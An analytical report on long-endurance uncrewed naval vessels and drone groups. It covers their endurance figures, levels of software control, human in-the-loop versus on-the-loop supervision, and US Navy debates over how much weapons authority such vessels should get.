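# Long-endurance naval drone groups and how much they may decide on their own

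## What the vessels are, how long they last, and what controlling a group means

A naval drone group is a set of vessels that operate without people aboard and share one mission. Software divides the work among them, and a human supervisor is responsible for the whole group. Most of the vessels are uncrewed surface vessels (USVs), which are boats or ships steered by remote operators, by their own software, or by each in turn.

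Some naval drones can stay at sea for weeks. Most aerial attack drones fly for minutes or hours, and one operator can follow such a flight from launch to impact. Watching a thirty-day patrol takes shifts of people and a radio link that works day and night, and an enemy can use a vessel's transmissions to find it. Navies therefore have to settle which decisions the software may make and how long it may run unwatched. It is disputed whether endurance itself pushes navies to let the software decide more or run unwatched for longer.

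*U.S. Navy Employment Options for Unmanned Surface Vehicles*, a 2013 report for the US Navy by the American research institute RAND, compared surface craft with uncrewed aircraft and submersibles of similar size. According to the report, a surface craft can move slowly for days or weeks without refuelling, because it doesn't have to burn fuel to stay up as an aircraft does. It also carries more for its size. RAND put the payload of a 7-metre inflatable boat at 700 kilograms and that of the somewhat longer Predator aircraft at 500. Surface craft have an energy advantage over submersibles because they can run diesel engines on air from the atmosphere, while vehicles under water have to use batteries or fuel cells.

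### Small boats, medium ships and underwater vehicles

Small USVs are boats of roughly 5 to 12 metres that navies buy in large numbers. The American example is the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot speedboat from the Maryland company BlackSea Technologies. The company has produced more than 300 of the Block 1 version, according to Naval News' *New Comet and Chaser USV by BlackSea Technologies*. The U.S. Navy assigns its small USVs to two squadrons for testing and experimentation, including launch and recovery from larger ships.

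The US Navy defines a medium USV as a vessel under 200 feet long that displaces less than 500 tons, about the size of a patrol craft (Congressional Research Service, 2025). The first two in American service are Sea Hunter and its sister Seahawk. The U.S. Navy's fact file *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* (2025) lists them at about 41 metres and 142 metric tons fully loaded, and describes them as sensor platforms that extend the view of crewed ships. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, developed Sea Hunter to find and trail submarines. At DARPA's *ACTUV Christening Embargoed Media Roundtable* (2016), programme manager Scott Littlefield said the agency chose a large hull because endurance, range, payload and the ability to keep working in bad weather all improve with size, and because a ship this big can leave a pier, cross an ocean and return without a host vessel to carry it.

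The plans for its successors have changed more than once. In 2025 the Navy merged its medium and large programmes into one, the Modular Attack Surface Craft. Gassler and Trinque (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels* that the Navy had cancelled the competition for that craft and would instead buy medium USVs from companies that prove their ships at sea. In September, Trevithick (2026) reported in *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel* that the Navy planned to order 30 ships, ten from each of three companies.

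Uncrewed underwater vehicles range from torpedo-sized survey craft to Boeing's Orca, which is as long as a small submarine. Orca runs submerged on batteries and recharges them with a diesel generator near the surface. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a submerged vehicle is out of ordinary contact even on a short voyage. Surface vessels can stay in radio contact, so they are a better test of whether endurance alone changes anything.

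### How long they last

Published endurance figures mix design targets, sellers' claims and demonstrated performance. The table lists these separately. Its first row is a loitering munition, an aerial weapon that circles while its operator or software looks for a target, then destroys itself in the strike.

| Craft | Endurance or range | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition (Switchblade 600) | about 40 minutes | claimed by the maker |
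| Ukrainian attack boat (Magura V5) | about 450 nautical miles | claimed by the maker |
| Small US boat (GARC, 2024 version) | over 400 nautical miles at 30 knots, or over 700 at 6 knots | claimed by the maker |
| GARC on patrol in the Middle East, 2026 | over 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles in total | demonstrated, but not as one voyage |
| Sea Hunter | 30 to 90 days; 10,000 nautical miles at 12 knots | designed |
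| Large underwater vehicle (Orca's prototype, Echo Voyager) | about 6,500 nautical miles | claimed by the maker |
| Wave Glider, a small ocean-research craft | about a year and 9,000 nautical miles | demonstrated |

Speed affects these endurance figures more than anything else, and vessels that stay at sea for weeks do so mostly by moving slowly. Defence Blog published the two GARC ranges when the Navy took delivery of its first boats, and they work out to about 13 hours at 30 knots and nearly five days at 6 knots. Sea Hunter would take about 35 days to cover 10,000 miles at 12 knots. DARPA planned around a notional 70-day mission because the ship would spend much of it loitering. Littlefield said that more loitering could extend the mission past 70 days and that running at top speed would make it much shorter. TWZ's *Navy’s Drone Ship Plans Get Shaken Up Again* quotes the Navy's current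 requirement for medium USVs as at least 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots with a 25-ton load, which would take about four days.

The demonstrated GARC total comes from a Pentagon spokesman, whom Jeans (2026) quoted in *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran* on the boats' patrols during the American campaign. The spokesman did not say how many boats shared the hours or how long the longest trip lasted. Dividing the distance by the hours gives an average speed below 5 knots, which fits slow patrolling. Jeans also reported that one GARC had become inoperable during a failed test in the region, and that another had earlier hit a boat at speed in a military test.

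Breakdowns can end a voyage long before the fuel runs out, because there is no crew aboard to do even simple maintenance such as changing a filter. Congress addressed this risk in a December 2025 provision, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Large Unmanned Surface Vessels (USVs)* (2026). It bars the Navy from accepting medium or large USVs until their propulsion and electrical systems have run for 720 continuous hours, or 30 days, without any maintenance or repair. The test may take place on land, so passing it doesn't show that a vessel can do useful work at sea for a month.

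### The ladder of control

"Autonomous" covers anything from a boat that holds a compass course to one that picks its own targets. To separate the steps between them, suppose four boats patrol the approaches to a harbour for three days, looking for vessels that might lay mines.

At the lowest level, remote steering, four operators each watch a video feed and control one boat's throttle and rudder from shore. The boats make no decisions, so a boat that loses its link has no one steering it. With waypoints, each operator draws a route on a chart and the boat's autopilot follows it. The operator can look away for a while, but someone still has to step in when a fishing vessel crosses the boat's path, unless the boat has collision-avoidance software.

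At the next level up, each boat carries out a mission. The operator marks out a stretch of water and tells the boat to search it and report. The boat plans its own track, gives way to traffic under the international collision rules, and may follow a suspicious vessel if its orders allow it. Sea Hunter operates at this level, under what DARPA called "sparse supervisory control". A person sends the ship to a point in the ocean by satellite link, and the ship plans the route, avoids other vessels on the way, and waits at its destination for another command. If told to search for a submarine, it can start trailing one it finds without further approval, but a person must order every change of mission.

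The next step is dividing a mission among vessels. Software called the group controller splits the task between the boats and splits it again as events change. The supervisor now gives the whole harbour approach to the group, and the controller divides it into four sectors. When one boat's engine fails, the controller extends the other three sectors to cover the gap. When a suspicious vessel appears, the controller picks a boat to follow it and moves a neighbouring boat into the space left behind. The supervisor approved these moves in advance through a standing order instead of ordering each one. A standing order is an instruction that stays in force until it expires or somebody withdraws it.

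Controlling several vessels from one station is different from having software divide a mission among them. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Navy's 2025 request to industry listed a single control station able to handle several USVs at once as a strongly desired feature. An operator at such a station might still give each boat its orders separately.

The top step is choosing targets, where the software decides whether to use a weapon against a particular target (the engagement decision). This step is separate from the ones below it. A lone boat with a homing sensor could select a target without belonging to any group, and a very capable group could divide up a search all week while people make every decision about weapons. RAND judged in 2013 that boats would need dramatic advances in identifying threats and using force before they could defend a port against fast attack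 craft entirely on their own.

Decisions are made at two levels. A single vessel handles its course and speed, its collision avoidance, its response to a failing pump, and its lost-link behaviour, which is what it is programmed to do when it loses contact with the supervisor. The group handles decisions that no single boat could make, which are where each boat goes, which one follows a contact, and whether three boats are still enough for the job. Engagement decisions can be made at either level, and in a group they can be made indirectly. If the standing order lets a boat attack any vessel the controller assigns to it, then making the assignment amounts to choosing the target, even if the software's designers classed that function as scheduling.

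### Endurance, unmonitored time and discretion

Endurance, unmonitored time and discretion often come up together in arguments about these vessels. Endurance is how long a vessel can stay at sea and do its job without refuelling or repair. Unmonitored time is time in which no person is watching the group or able to change its orders. Discretion is the choices the group controller is permitted to make without asking a person. Software that can recognise a warship therefore has no discretion over targets if its orders forbid it to attack.

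A vessel might patrol for a month under continuous satellite monitoring, with permission to do nothing on its own except follow its route and avoid collisions. It would have an endurance of 720 hours, no unmonitored time and little discretion. The Wave Glider in the table came fairly close to this in practice. It ran on wave and solar energy from San Francisco to Australia, and RAND notes that it transmitted ocean and weather data throughout the trip.

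An anti-ship missile with its own radar and no data link is the opposite case. It flies for only minutes, but nobody can monitor, recall or redirect it after launch. If its radar detects several ships, its software chooses which one to hit, so it has more discretion over the use of force than the month-long patrol did.

The longest silent interval, meaning the longest single stretch of unmonitored time in a mission, often matters more than the total. Two groups might each spend 60 hours of a month out of contact, one in sixty gaps of an hour and the other in a single stretch of two and a half days. A supervisor can correct the first group's mistakes within the hour, but the second group's could go uncorrected for the whole stretch. Jamming or a broken antenna can cause such an interval. A navy may also choose one by imposing emission control, a deliberate radio and radar silence that keeps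 an enemy from locating a vessel by its signals. The 2025 request to industry was for vessels that could avoid collisions while forbidden to transmit and could safely continue the mission after losing contact with the control station.

RAND's report describes a "control triangle" of autonomy, assured communications and complexity. A more complex mission or environment demands more autonomy, better communications, or both, and a better link can replace some autonomy, or the reverse. Endurance belongs to a separate triangle, familiar to naval architects, in which it competes with speed and payload. On this account, a longer voyage calls for more autonomy only if it also makes the link less dependable or the task more complex. It may well do both, but that has to be shown for each mission.

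Two common phrases describe a person's role when the software has some discretion over weapons. With a human "in the loop", the software waits until a person approves the particular action. With a human "on the loop", the software goes ahead unless a person watching stops it. Suppose one of the four harbour boats classifies a vessel as a minelayer. With a human in the loop, the boat sends a picture and holds its fire until the supervisor approves an attack. With a human on the loop, it announces an attack and proceeds unless the supervisor objects in time.

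The difference is greatest when the radio fails. A boat that needs approval to attack will not fire, whereas one that may attack unless a person objects will go ahead with nobody on the loop, unless its lost-link behaviour forbids it. Robert Work, the US deputy defence secretary when DARPA christened Sea Hunter, said that if the Navy ever armed the ship, a person would always make the decision to use lethal force, from a distance. That promise puts a human in the loop, and it holds during a loss of contact only if the ship cannot fire until contact returns.

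There are three competing views on how longer endurance affects what naval drones should decide on their own. The first is that people cannot direct every move of a mission lasting several weeks, especially under jamming or radio silence, so navies that want long missions will have to give the software wider discretion. The second is that endurance mainly adds hours of sailing, watching and waiting, and that people, some of them aboard crewed ships nearby, can keep making the important decisions however long the voyage lasts. The third is that unmonitored time is dangerous in itself, because even a narrow standing order can become wrong while nobody is there to withdraw it.

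## The view that long missions require wider machine authority

Naval officers and analysts who favour wider discretion want commanders to set the mission and its limits in advance and let software decide the rest. They disagree about whether that includes firing weapons, and several are vague about it.

### Why the US Navy wants so many

Admiral Daryl Caudle, the US Navy's chief of naval operations, unveiled a framework called the Fighting Instructions in a speech on 9 February 2026, summarised in the U.S. Naval War College's *Chief of Naval Operations Announces Navy’s “Fighting Instructions”* (2026). The framework's "hedge strategy" keeps the main fleet and adds "tailored forces", groups that draw on uncrewed aircraft, boats and submersibles to deal with a particular problem. JED's *US Navy Fighting Instructions Emphasize EMSO* (2026) quotes their purpose as "solving specific shortfalls,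 improving lethality and enhancing resiliency".

The shortfalls arise because the fleet is too small for its work. The day after the speech, Caudle told a conference in San Diego that the Navy could no longer plan on having better equipment and greater mass than its enemies, Janes (2026) reported. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in Breaking Defense's *A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship* that the fleet keeps shrinking and cannot meet current demand. One carrier, the Gerald R. Ford, had spent 326 days at sea. Uncrewed vessels offer more hulls for less money, and Rear Admiral Michael Mattis told a 2025 panel that the U.S. Navy needs them "at size and scale" and cheap enough to lose.

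These are reasons to buy many vessels, but they don't settle who should command them. In February, Caudle described an "unmanned dilemma" over how to fit the vessels into the fleet. He said he was not ready to publish a strategy for them because the Navy was still working out the command structure.

### Lost links, radio silence and scarce people

"Communications will be disrupted," Caudle said in San Diego. Distance makes this worse. In October he told a symposium in Venice that uncrewed systems might have proved themselves in Ukraine, but that doing the same across 5,000 nautical miles of Pacific was a different problem. His remark, reported in Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?*, was about distance, not how much software should decide. The same article notes that drones could also lose contact if the enemy sinks the ship that controls them. In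 *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, Babick writes that one of the first things a destroyer's second-in-command should ask is whether the software will still work when the satellite link drops. How often links fail in practice has to be measured, but a navy planning for war must assume that some will.

Even with a good link, a vessel risks revealing its position whenever it transmits a request for permission. The Fighting Instructions give a prominent place to attacks on an opponent's sensors, communications and targeting, according to JED. A navy that plans such attacks must expect to face them as well. A vessel under emission control can't send requests, but it can still receive broadcasts, so a supervisor can recall it unless the enemy is jamming the signal. Radio silence is therefore a good reason to let a vessel act without requesting permission, but a weaker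 reason to put it beyond recall.

People are also scarce. George Galdorisi, a retired captain who works at a Navy research centre, writes in AFCEA's *The U.S. Navy Breaks New Ground With Unmanned Autonomy* that most of the Navy's uncrewed craft still need a controller all the time to steer, run the sensors and sort through the data. An article on the Alaska Veterans Museum website points out that each operator who works from a ship needs a bunk and meals and creates administrative work for others. A thousand vessels with one operator each at a time, in three eight-hour shifts, would need 3,000 operators, plus more to cover illness and leave.

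Bandwidth is also limited. Kristenson, in *The Ghost Armada Problem*, observes that a ship's crew never sends everything it sees to shore. Sailors notice that a contact doesn't fit the usual traffic, compare a radar emission with one from the night before, and report what matters. Without a crew, software has to do that filtering, or data on an important contact may wait in a queue behind hours of recordings of empty sea.

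The last step in the argument concerns endurance. Taylor, in *The Coming Ghost Fleet*, describes a possible shift towards uncrewed warships, without berths or galleys, that would operate for months. Suppose such a ship finds an unidentified warship on its twelfth day of patrol but needs permission to leave its sector, and the link is down for six hours. At 15 knots, the unidentified warship could be anywhere within 90 nautical miles of its last known position by the time an answer arrives, and the patrol would have produced only an outdated position report. Kristenson concludes that a force under electronic attack cannot depend on "continuous permission from a distant headquarters".

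### How much they would hand over

Kristenson's allocation is the most exact. Each vessel would handle navigation, self-protection and tightly bounded tasks. A local cluster of vessels would act as a group controller, combining its vessels' observations and reassigning the vessels to new search areas. People on a crewed ship or at a forward command post would make the "higher-consequence judgments", and headquarters ashore would supply context and new tasks when the network allowed. Most attacks would presumably count as high-consequence, but self-protection could mean either turning away from an approaching boat or shooting at it.

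Bryan Clark, a retired submarine officer at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, goes somewhat further. His *One Size Doesn't Fit All* places hedge forces at allied bases near a likely war, where they deter an attacker because they could respond quickly and "potentially automatically". Two years earlier, *CJADC2 needs a hedge to succeed* (Clark and Patt, 2024) compared such a force for Taiwan to a mobile minefield. Clark still wants people in command, and suggests that small crewed warships lead the uncrewed ones. But he also told Fabey, in *Analysis indicates US Navy should shift from teaming manned and unmanned force*, that tying crewed and uncrewed forces together holds both back, so under his plan the nearest person might often be some distance away.

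One of Clark's proposals would deal with bad communications without giving ships more discretion. Hudson's wargames and modelling favoured uncrewed missile ships carrying 16 to 32 weapons each. Ships with fewer weapons often cannot get through a target's defences alone and have to coordinate an attack, which is difficult over a failing network. A ship with a bigger magazine has less need to coordinate.

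Galdorisi calls "machine-directed action" against threats at sea a strategic imperative, and his evidence is a 2025 demonstration for the Pentagon's Joint Staff. The boat builder Martac and the software developer TurbineOne fitted three boats with cameras, infrared sensors and radar. Software on each boat detected and classified vessels acting as threats. When one boat confirmed a contact, it messaged the others over a local radio network, and all three accelerated into formation to overtake the vessel. A 2024 Pentagon request for interceptor boats sought similar group pursuit. Galdorisi reports that software handled targeting and interception, but he reports no weapons fire and doesn't say who would have approved it.

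The U.S. Naval Institute's *Don’t Be Afraid of the Robots* (2019) argues that the Navy will depend on autonomy as combat speeds up. It cites Phalanx, an existing ship's gun that can automatically engage an incoming threat on detecting it. But a destroyer needs Phalanx because missiles arrive in seconds, and that need is the same however long the ship has been at sea. The crew who switched the gun on are also nearby.

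### Distant captains and command by negation

Advocates often appeal to the Navy's habits of command. Before the telegraph, a captain on a foreign station sailed with written orders and might wait months for a reply to any question. The orders gave him a purpose and some limits, within which he decided which ships to chase, when to negotiate and sometimes whether to fight. Kristenson proposes much the same arrangement for software, with commanders defining the mission, priorities, boundaries and permitted actions before communications fail.

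The US Navy developed command by negation more recently, during the Cold War, when Soviet missiles could have arrived faster than one person could approve each response. Under this practice, the admiral in charge of a carrier group gives subordinate commanders responsibility for air defence, submarine hunting and other tasks. They act without waiting for approval and keep the admiral informed, and the admiral steps in only to forbid something.

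Under command by negation, the admiral is in effect a human on the loop. When a drone group is in radio silence, this becomes full delegation within whatever limits the standing order sets. The distant captain is a better comparison, because nobody expected to be able to stop him.

His history only partly supports the idea that long missions need wide discretion. Captains had been free mostly because messages travelled slowly. Undersea cables and then radio let governments direct them much more closely, although the oceans were as wide as before.

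The system also had failures. In 1842 Commodore Thomas ap Catesby Jones, who commanded the US squadron in the Pacific, seized the port of Monterey in California because he believed that war had broken out with Mexico. He soon found more recent newspapers ashore, realised that there was no war, and handed the town back. The government removed him from command. Jones had acted on bad information, but he could understand what the newer reports meant for his orders and undo most of the damage.

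Navies trusted their captains because they had trained them for years and watched them in smaller commands first. Testing is the nearest equivalent for software. It can cover far more situations than a young officer will ever meet, but mostly ones the testers thought to include. A flaw that testing misses will be in every vessel running the same version, so many vessels could make the same mistake at once, which would seldom happen with human captains.

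Captains also understood their admiral's purpose well enough to guess what he would want in situations his orders did not cover. Software can store a list of priorities and prohibitions, and more capable systems may interpret a commander's written intent. A navy would need evidence that they do this reliably at sea, against an enemy trying to mislead them. Kristenson's editor shows how hard that judgement can be with an example from the 1991 Gulf War. Lieutenant Commander Michael Riley, aboard the British destroyer HMS Gloucester, had about 90 seconds to decide whether a radar track was an Iraqi missile or a returning American aircraft, which would have followed almost the same path. No distant supervisor could have helped him in that time, which favours delegation, but a navy would also find this kind of decision the hardest to hand to software.

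A captain who exceeded his orders knew he could lose his ship or face a court martial. Software can't be punished, so the officer who issued the standing order and the people who approved the system are accountable instead. Kristenson asks for decision logs that would let commanders reconstruct what a vessel did and why. Such logs help investigators afterwards, but they don't restrain the vessel during the mission as the prospect of a court martial restrained a captain.

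### From sharing tasks to firing weapons

Lost links, radio silence and a shortage of operators make a good case for delegating navigation, searching and the division of work. They make a much weaker case for delegating engagement decisions. The ship that found a warship on its twelfth day needed permission to follow it, and following doesn't require a weapon. A group could also send one vessel back into radio range with a report while the others kept the warship in sight. To justify letting the software attack, an advocate also has to show that the mission requires firing while the group is out of radio contact, that no crewed ship or aircraft could do it instead, and that waiting would do more harm than occasionally attacking the wrong vessel.

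Many missions involve no firing. Galdorisi treats reconnaissance as the basic job of these vessels, and Caudle told reporters in April that carrying food and parts to other ships was a major use for them. Before the carrier Theodore Roosevelt deployed with an uncrewed vessel this autumn, the RAND researcher Bradley Martin told Breaking Defense that the Navy was probably not yet ready to have the Seahawk fire weapons. But the Navy seems to be moving toward armed use. Acting Navy secretary Hung Cao invited listeners to imagine "more guns out there" when he announced the deployment in October, according to Shephard.

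The premise about communications is also open to dispute. CSBA, a Washington research institute, notes that Ukraine controlled its attack boats remotely even in contested conditions, and it expects networks of small satellites to make the problem manageable. Caudle's point about distance limits how far the Black Sea is a guide to the Pacific. Still, a navy can invest in better links as well as more independent software. Schofield looks to commercial cloud computing for ways to organise naval communications networks in *Bandwidth as a Service for Naval Forces*.

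Advocates can reply that an armed vessel that may not fire while out of contact is useless when the navy most needs it. Under a rule like the one Robert Work promised for Sea Hunter, an enemy could disarm a whole group by cutting its link, which would be far easier than sinking it. The rule would also weaken the deterrence Clark hopes for, which depends on the attacker expecting a prompt response. Navies have left mines unattended for well over a century, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for appropriate human judgement without requiring a person to approve every shot.

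The reply is most convincing for something like an invasion of Taiwan, where a group might guard a strait in which nearly every large ship belongs to the enemy. Before contact failed, a commander could authorise attacks inside a marked area for a fixed number of hours. But the pace of the battle would create the need for that authority, and boats that had left port the same morning would need it just as much. Clark's hedge forces, waiting at bases close to the fighting, could need wide discretion over weapons but very little endurance.

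On a month-long patrol among fishing boats and merchant ships, by contrast, a vessel may lose contact because an antenna has broken. It can hold its fire, keep watching and following other ships, and report when the link returns. If it attacks the wrong ship, it could start a war that nobody ashore had chosen.

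## The view that endurance adds time at sea but little machine authority

A drone vessel can spend most of a month at sea sailing, watching and waiting. On this view, greater endurance gives a navy more coverage, while people still make the few decisions that matter. Much of the support comes from US Navy officials talking about particular ships and budgets, so the general claim about endurance is an inference from what they said.

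### Sending the important decisions to people

Suppose a vessel patrols for 30 days, or 720 hours, and meets 20 contacts that need a person's judgement. At 15 minutes each, those contacts take five hours of a supervisor's time, less than 1% of the voyage. A 60-day patrol might produce 40 such contacts, but none would be harder to judge or more urgent because the vessel had been out longer. One supervisor could handle contacts from several vessels, which would ease the shortage of operators.

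Rebecca Gassler, then in charge of buying the Navy's robotic systems, and Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, the Navy's director of surface warfare, described the service's plans to senators in April 2026. They wrote that crewed ships "will assure command and control" of uncrewed systems in the hardest combat conditions. They compared uncrewed vessels to the Navy's Scouting Force of a century ago, whose cruisers and destroyers did large-scale reconnaissance. The new vessels would scout, screen, harass and wear down an enemy, and the main fleet would "finish the job".

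Gassler and Trinque see jamming as a reason to keep people nearby, while advocates of wider discretion see it as a reason to let software take over. A destroyer a few miles away can use a short-range directional link, which is harder for a distant enemy to detect or jam than a satellite transmission. A drone group that stayed with such a ship could spend months at sea without being far from a person.

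Arming an uncrewed ship doesn't have to give its software much more authority. The Congressional Research Service describes Navy plans to use large USVs as "adjunct weapon magazines", meaning extra stores of missiles that sail with crewed ships. A destroyer's crew could find a target, decide to attack it and order the uncrewed ship to launch. The uncrewed ship's software might steer, keep formation and manage the engines throughout the deployment without choosing any targets.

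Navy engineers had already tried a similar division of work on a much smaller vessel. The Naval Surface Warfare Center Dahlgren Division's *Navy, Marine Corps Leaders Witness New Expeditionary Warfare USV in Action* (2019) describes a 40-foot boat with Hellfire missiles and a heavy machine gun, which the engineers demonstrated at a Marine Corps base in North Carolina. The boat searched for possible threats on its own, and its weapon system could identify targets and alert an operator ashore or on another ship. The operator would "decide when to engage", according to Bob Gripshover, the technical programme manager. The boat was working close to shore during an exercise, so the demonstration had little to do with endurance.

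At the 2026 hearing, Trinque said the Navy's approach used "local autonomy without sacrificing the accountability" of command at sea (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, 2026). He didn't say what local autonomy would include, and no senator asked who would approve an attack. An admiral could remain in command by approving every shot, or by issuing a standing order and keeping the power to cancel it, which is called command by negation.

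### How much time a slow vessel gives

A boat travelling at 15 knots takes two hours to reach a target 30 nautical miles away, which gives a supervisor time to study the boat's pictures, compare the contact with shipping records, consult a lawyer or a senior officer, and perhaps send an aircraft for a closer look. An anti-ship missile flying at 550 knots covers the same distance in a little over three minutes, so a ship's crew can do little more than follow a drill.

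The time available is the distance divided by the closing speed. If the target is also approaching at 15 knots, a two-hour approach takes one hour. A small boat attacking at 30 knots takes an hour from the same starting point and covers the last three miles in six minutes. People therefore have to decide early, or at least be watching when the boat gets close.

Supervisors also have to be in contact with the boats. A boat closing on a stationary target at 15 knots covers 90 nautical miles during a six-hour outage, so it would have to send its request from at least that far away to get an answer before it arrived. It could instead wait at a distance, but it might lose the target. Slow movement therefore helps a supervisor most when outages are short compared with the time the approach takes.

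The argument is also about attacking, but a vessel may have to defend itself. A slow hull gives no extra time against a fast missile, because the missile's speed determines how long the defender has. Gripshover himself said that one purpose of the automation was to let people and machines react fast enough to several incoming threats. In 2021, Vice Admiral James Kilby, then in charge of the Navy's warfighting requirements, told a House subcommittee about plans for a proposed large uncrewed ship with 32 missile launch cells. He said the Navy would start with strikes and leave defence against ballistic missiles for later, because reacting to an attack was much more complex (House Armed Services Committee, *Unmanned Systems of the Department of the Navy*, 2022). People can choose the target of a planned strike well before launch.

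Having no crew aboard removes some of the pressure to fire quickly. A navy that hesitates to fire from a destroyer may lose hundreds of sailors, but it could choose to lose an empty vessel rather than let software shoot at something a person hasn't identified. Gassler and Trinque expect medium USVs to take greater risks than the Navy's planned crewed frigate. But each vessel still costs around $40 million (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M*), and weapons could add to the loss. Kilby worried in 2021 about sending out "our most precious magazines" without an escort. A navy would probably sacrifice a sensor ship more readily than one loaded with 32 missiles, so the case for automatic self-defence depends partly on the cargo, and much less on the number of days at sea.

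### Fuel, repairs and escorts

The other argument for this view is that a vessel carrying a month's fuel may need people to service its machinery long before the fuel runs out. Each time they come, they can check what the vessel has been doing.

Before the carrier Theodore Roosevelt sailed, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Breaking Defense that its uncrewed companion, Seahawk, might need refuelling more often than the other ships in the group. That would mean more visits by oilers, the ships that refuel a fleet at sea, which are vulnerable to attack. Clark also warned that Seahawk could fall behind on a fast passage. In the same interview, he said it had "very long endurance" and could work as a sensor far from the carrier. Both can be true if Seahawk can patrol slowly for weeks but burns fuel much faster when keeping pace with a carrier.

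The Navy's newer requirement of 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots leads to the same problem. A ship that just met it would have to refuel at least once on a 5,000-mile crossing at that speed, and with only one refueling it would arrive with empty tanks.

Repairs can also bring people back. USNI News' *Lawmakers Question Who Will Shepherd Navy's Future Unmanned Fleet* (2021) reported doubts in Congress about whether machinery could run for long periods "without regular human intervention". At that year's hearing, Kilby asked whether a vessel could last for the whole mission with enough backup systems. The Congressional Research Service suggested that year that the Navy's large USVs might better be called "optionally or lightly manned ships", because they might sometimes carry a few crew members, especially in the early years.

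Suppose a crewed ship meets an uncrewed group every seven days to deliver fuel and spare parts. The ship's officers could read the vessels' logs, replace an outdated standing order or send a faulty vessel home, so no order would have to stay valid for more than a week. A 60-day mission would become a series of short ones, and the vessels' ability to stay out alone for longer would matter little.

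But regular visits are a weak substitute for supervision. A group that meets an oiler on Monday could be out of contact until the following Monday, and a mistake about a target might become irreversible within minutes. The people who bring the fuel may also have no authority over the mission. An escort that stays with the group is much more useful, but it takes up a crewed ship that the Navy hoped to free for other work. In 2021 Kilby was still asking whether an escort made sense.

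This argument could also lose force as the machinery improves. In *Department of the Navy Unmanned Systems*, their written testimony for the House hearing, Stefany, Kilby and Smith (2021) wanted vessels with the endurance to operate with "infrequent human interaction". If engineers build them, people will have fewer practical reasons to visit the vessels. The case for leaving weapons decisions to people would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on how well the machinery works.

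### Whether this is a rule, a practice or an intention

The official statements don't establish a permanent rule. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Congress's 2021 defence act barred the Navy from installing lethal weapons on large uncrewed ships until the defence secretary had met a condition, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. That provision dealt with when the Navy could install weapons. Representative Jim Langevin wanted more, though his demand didn't bind the Navy. In Seapower's *Lawmakers Leery of Navy's Still Vague Mission Plans for New Unmanned Systems*, he said there should be "always a human in the loop" and warned against delegating too much to artificial intelligence when using force.

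The 2021 testimony comes closest to directly promising human control of weapons, but its wording leaves room for change. Stefany and colleagues wrote that the large vessel would operate "initially in conjunction with manned surface combatants" and under the positive control of a "man-in-the-loop" when using weapons. "Initially" may apply only to sailing with crewed ships, or also to human control of weapons. They described the medium vessel as a sensor ship with "man in/on the loop oversight", which could mean that a human has no more than a veto.

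Practice fits the view better. Clark expected Seahawk to gather intelligence on its 2026 deployment and perhaps carry out electronic warfare, such as jamming. Bradley Martin of RAND doubted that it would fire weapons yet, but expected the Navy to study how it might usefully carry missiles. Navy budget documents quoted by the Congressional Research Service also put sensing first for the now-cancelled Modular Attack Surface Craft. So people have kept control of weapons decisions on these larger ships partly because few have arisen.

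Slow procurement may also partly explain the lack of armed ships. *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the Navy had spent decades developing uncrewed systems but had limited success turning them into acquisition programmes. GAO attributed this to changes of leadership and shifting priorities. Small boats have been an exception to the emphasis on sensing. Gassler told the senators that the Navy's original small USVs were mostly for one-way attack, in which the boat destroys itself against its target. She didn't say who would choose the target. A person can still make that choice, as Ukraine's operators have shown.

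The Navy intends to arm more vessels. It plans to put weapons, sensors, communications relays and supplies in standard 20- or 40-foot shipping containers, which many kinds of ship can carry. The vessel supplies electricity, cooling water and a data connection, and the container holds the rest of the system. Trinque told the hearing that the Navy had $1.5 billion for such payloads, some of which would go on frigates and other ships. The Navy was already buying equipment to meet a specific Pacific Fleet requirement that he didn't describe, and he expected later containers to include weapons with "kinetic effects", the military term for physical destruction. Gassler expected the Navy to have about 70 medium USVs eventually.

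Containers would let the same ship carry a radar on one voyage and missiles on the next, with no change to its hull or engines. Any limit on the software's discretion would therefore have to depend on the payload and the mission. Letting a group controller send the nearest vessel after a contact is fairly harmless when every vessel carries a radar, but much less so when one carries missiles and may attack whatever it is sent after.

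Acting Navy secretary Hung Cao made his remark about "more guns out there" on 14 October, six days after the carrier group deployed. Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, reported that he was on an Army conference panel with defence secretary Pete Hegseth and that he called the uncrewed vessel a "force multiplier". Caudle had pointed to Seahawk in April, but Cao didn't name the vessel and Navy spokespeople wouldn't confirm the model. Cao's remark also doesn't establish that the vessel was armed. He could have meant more missiles under the control of a destroyer's crew, which would fit the April testimony.

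Keeping people in charge is harder when no crewed ship is near. The budget documents for the cancelled craft described deployments lasting weeks, both with carrier groups and "independently". Gassler and Trinque said in April that uncrewed vessels were "not standalone assets", but an armed vessel operating alone would have to get its orders over a long-distance link. They did not say in their testimony that such a vessel must hold its fire if the link fails.

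## The view that unsupervised time is itself the danger

An armed vessel that loses its link may operate for hours or days before anyone ashore learns what it has been doing. On the third view of endurance, this time is a hazard even if the vessel's orders are narrow. The software may repeat a mistake until a person notices and steps in, and the situation at sea may change so much that the orders no longer fit it.

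### How much can go wrong before someone steps in

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Paul Scharre (2016) judges a weapon partly by its "damage potential", the harm it could do between when it starts to fail and when a person can correct it. This depends on how dangerous the task is, how long correction takes, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. Damage potential is separate from the probability of failure, so a weapon that failed less often than a person could still be the bigger risk if each failure did far more harm.

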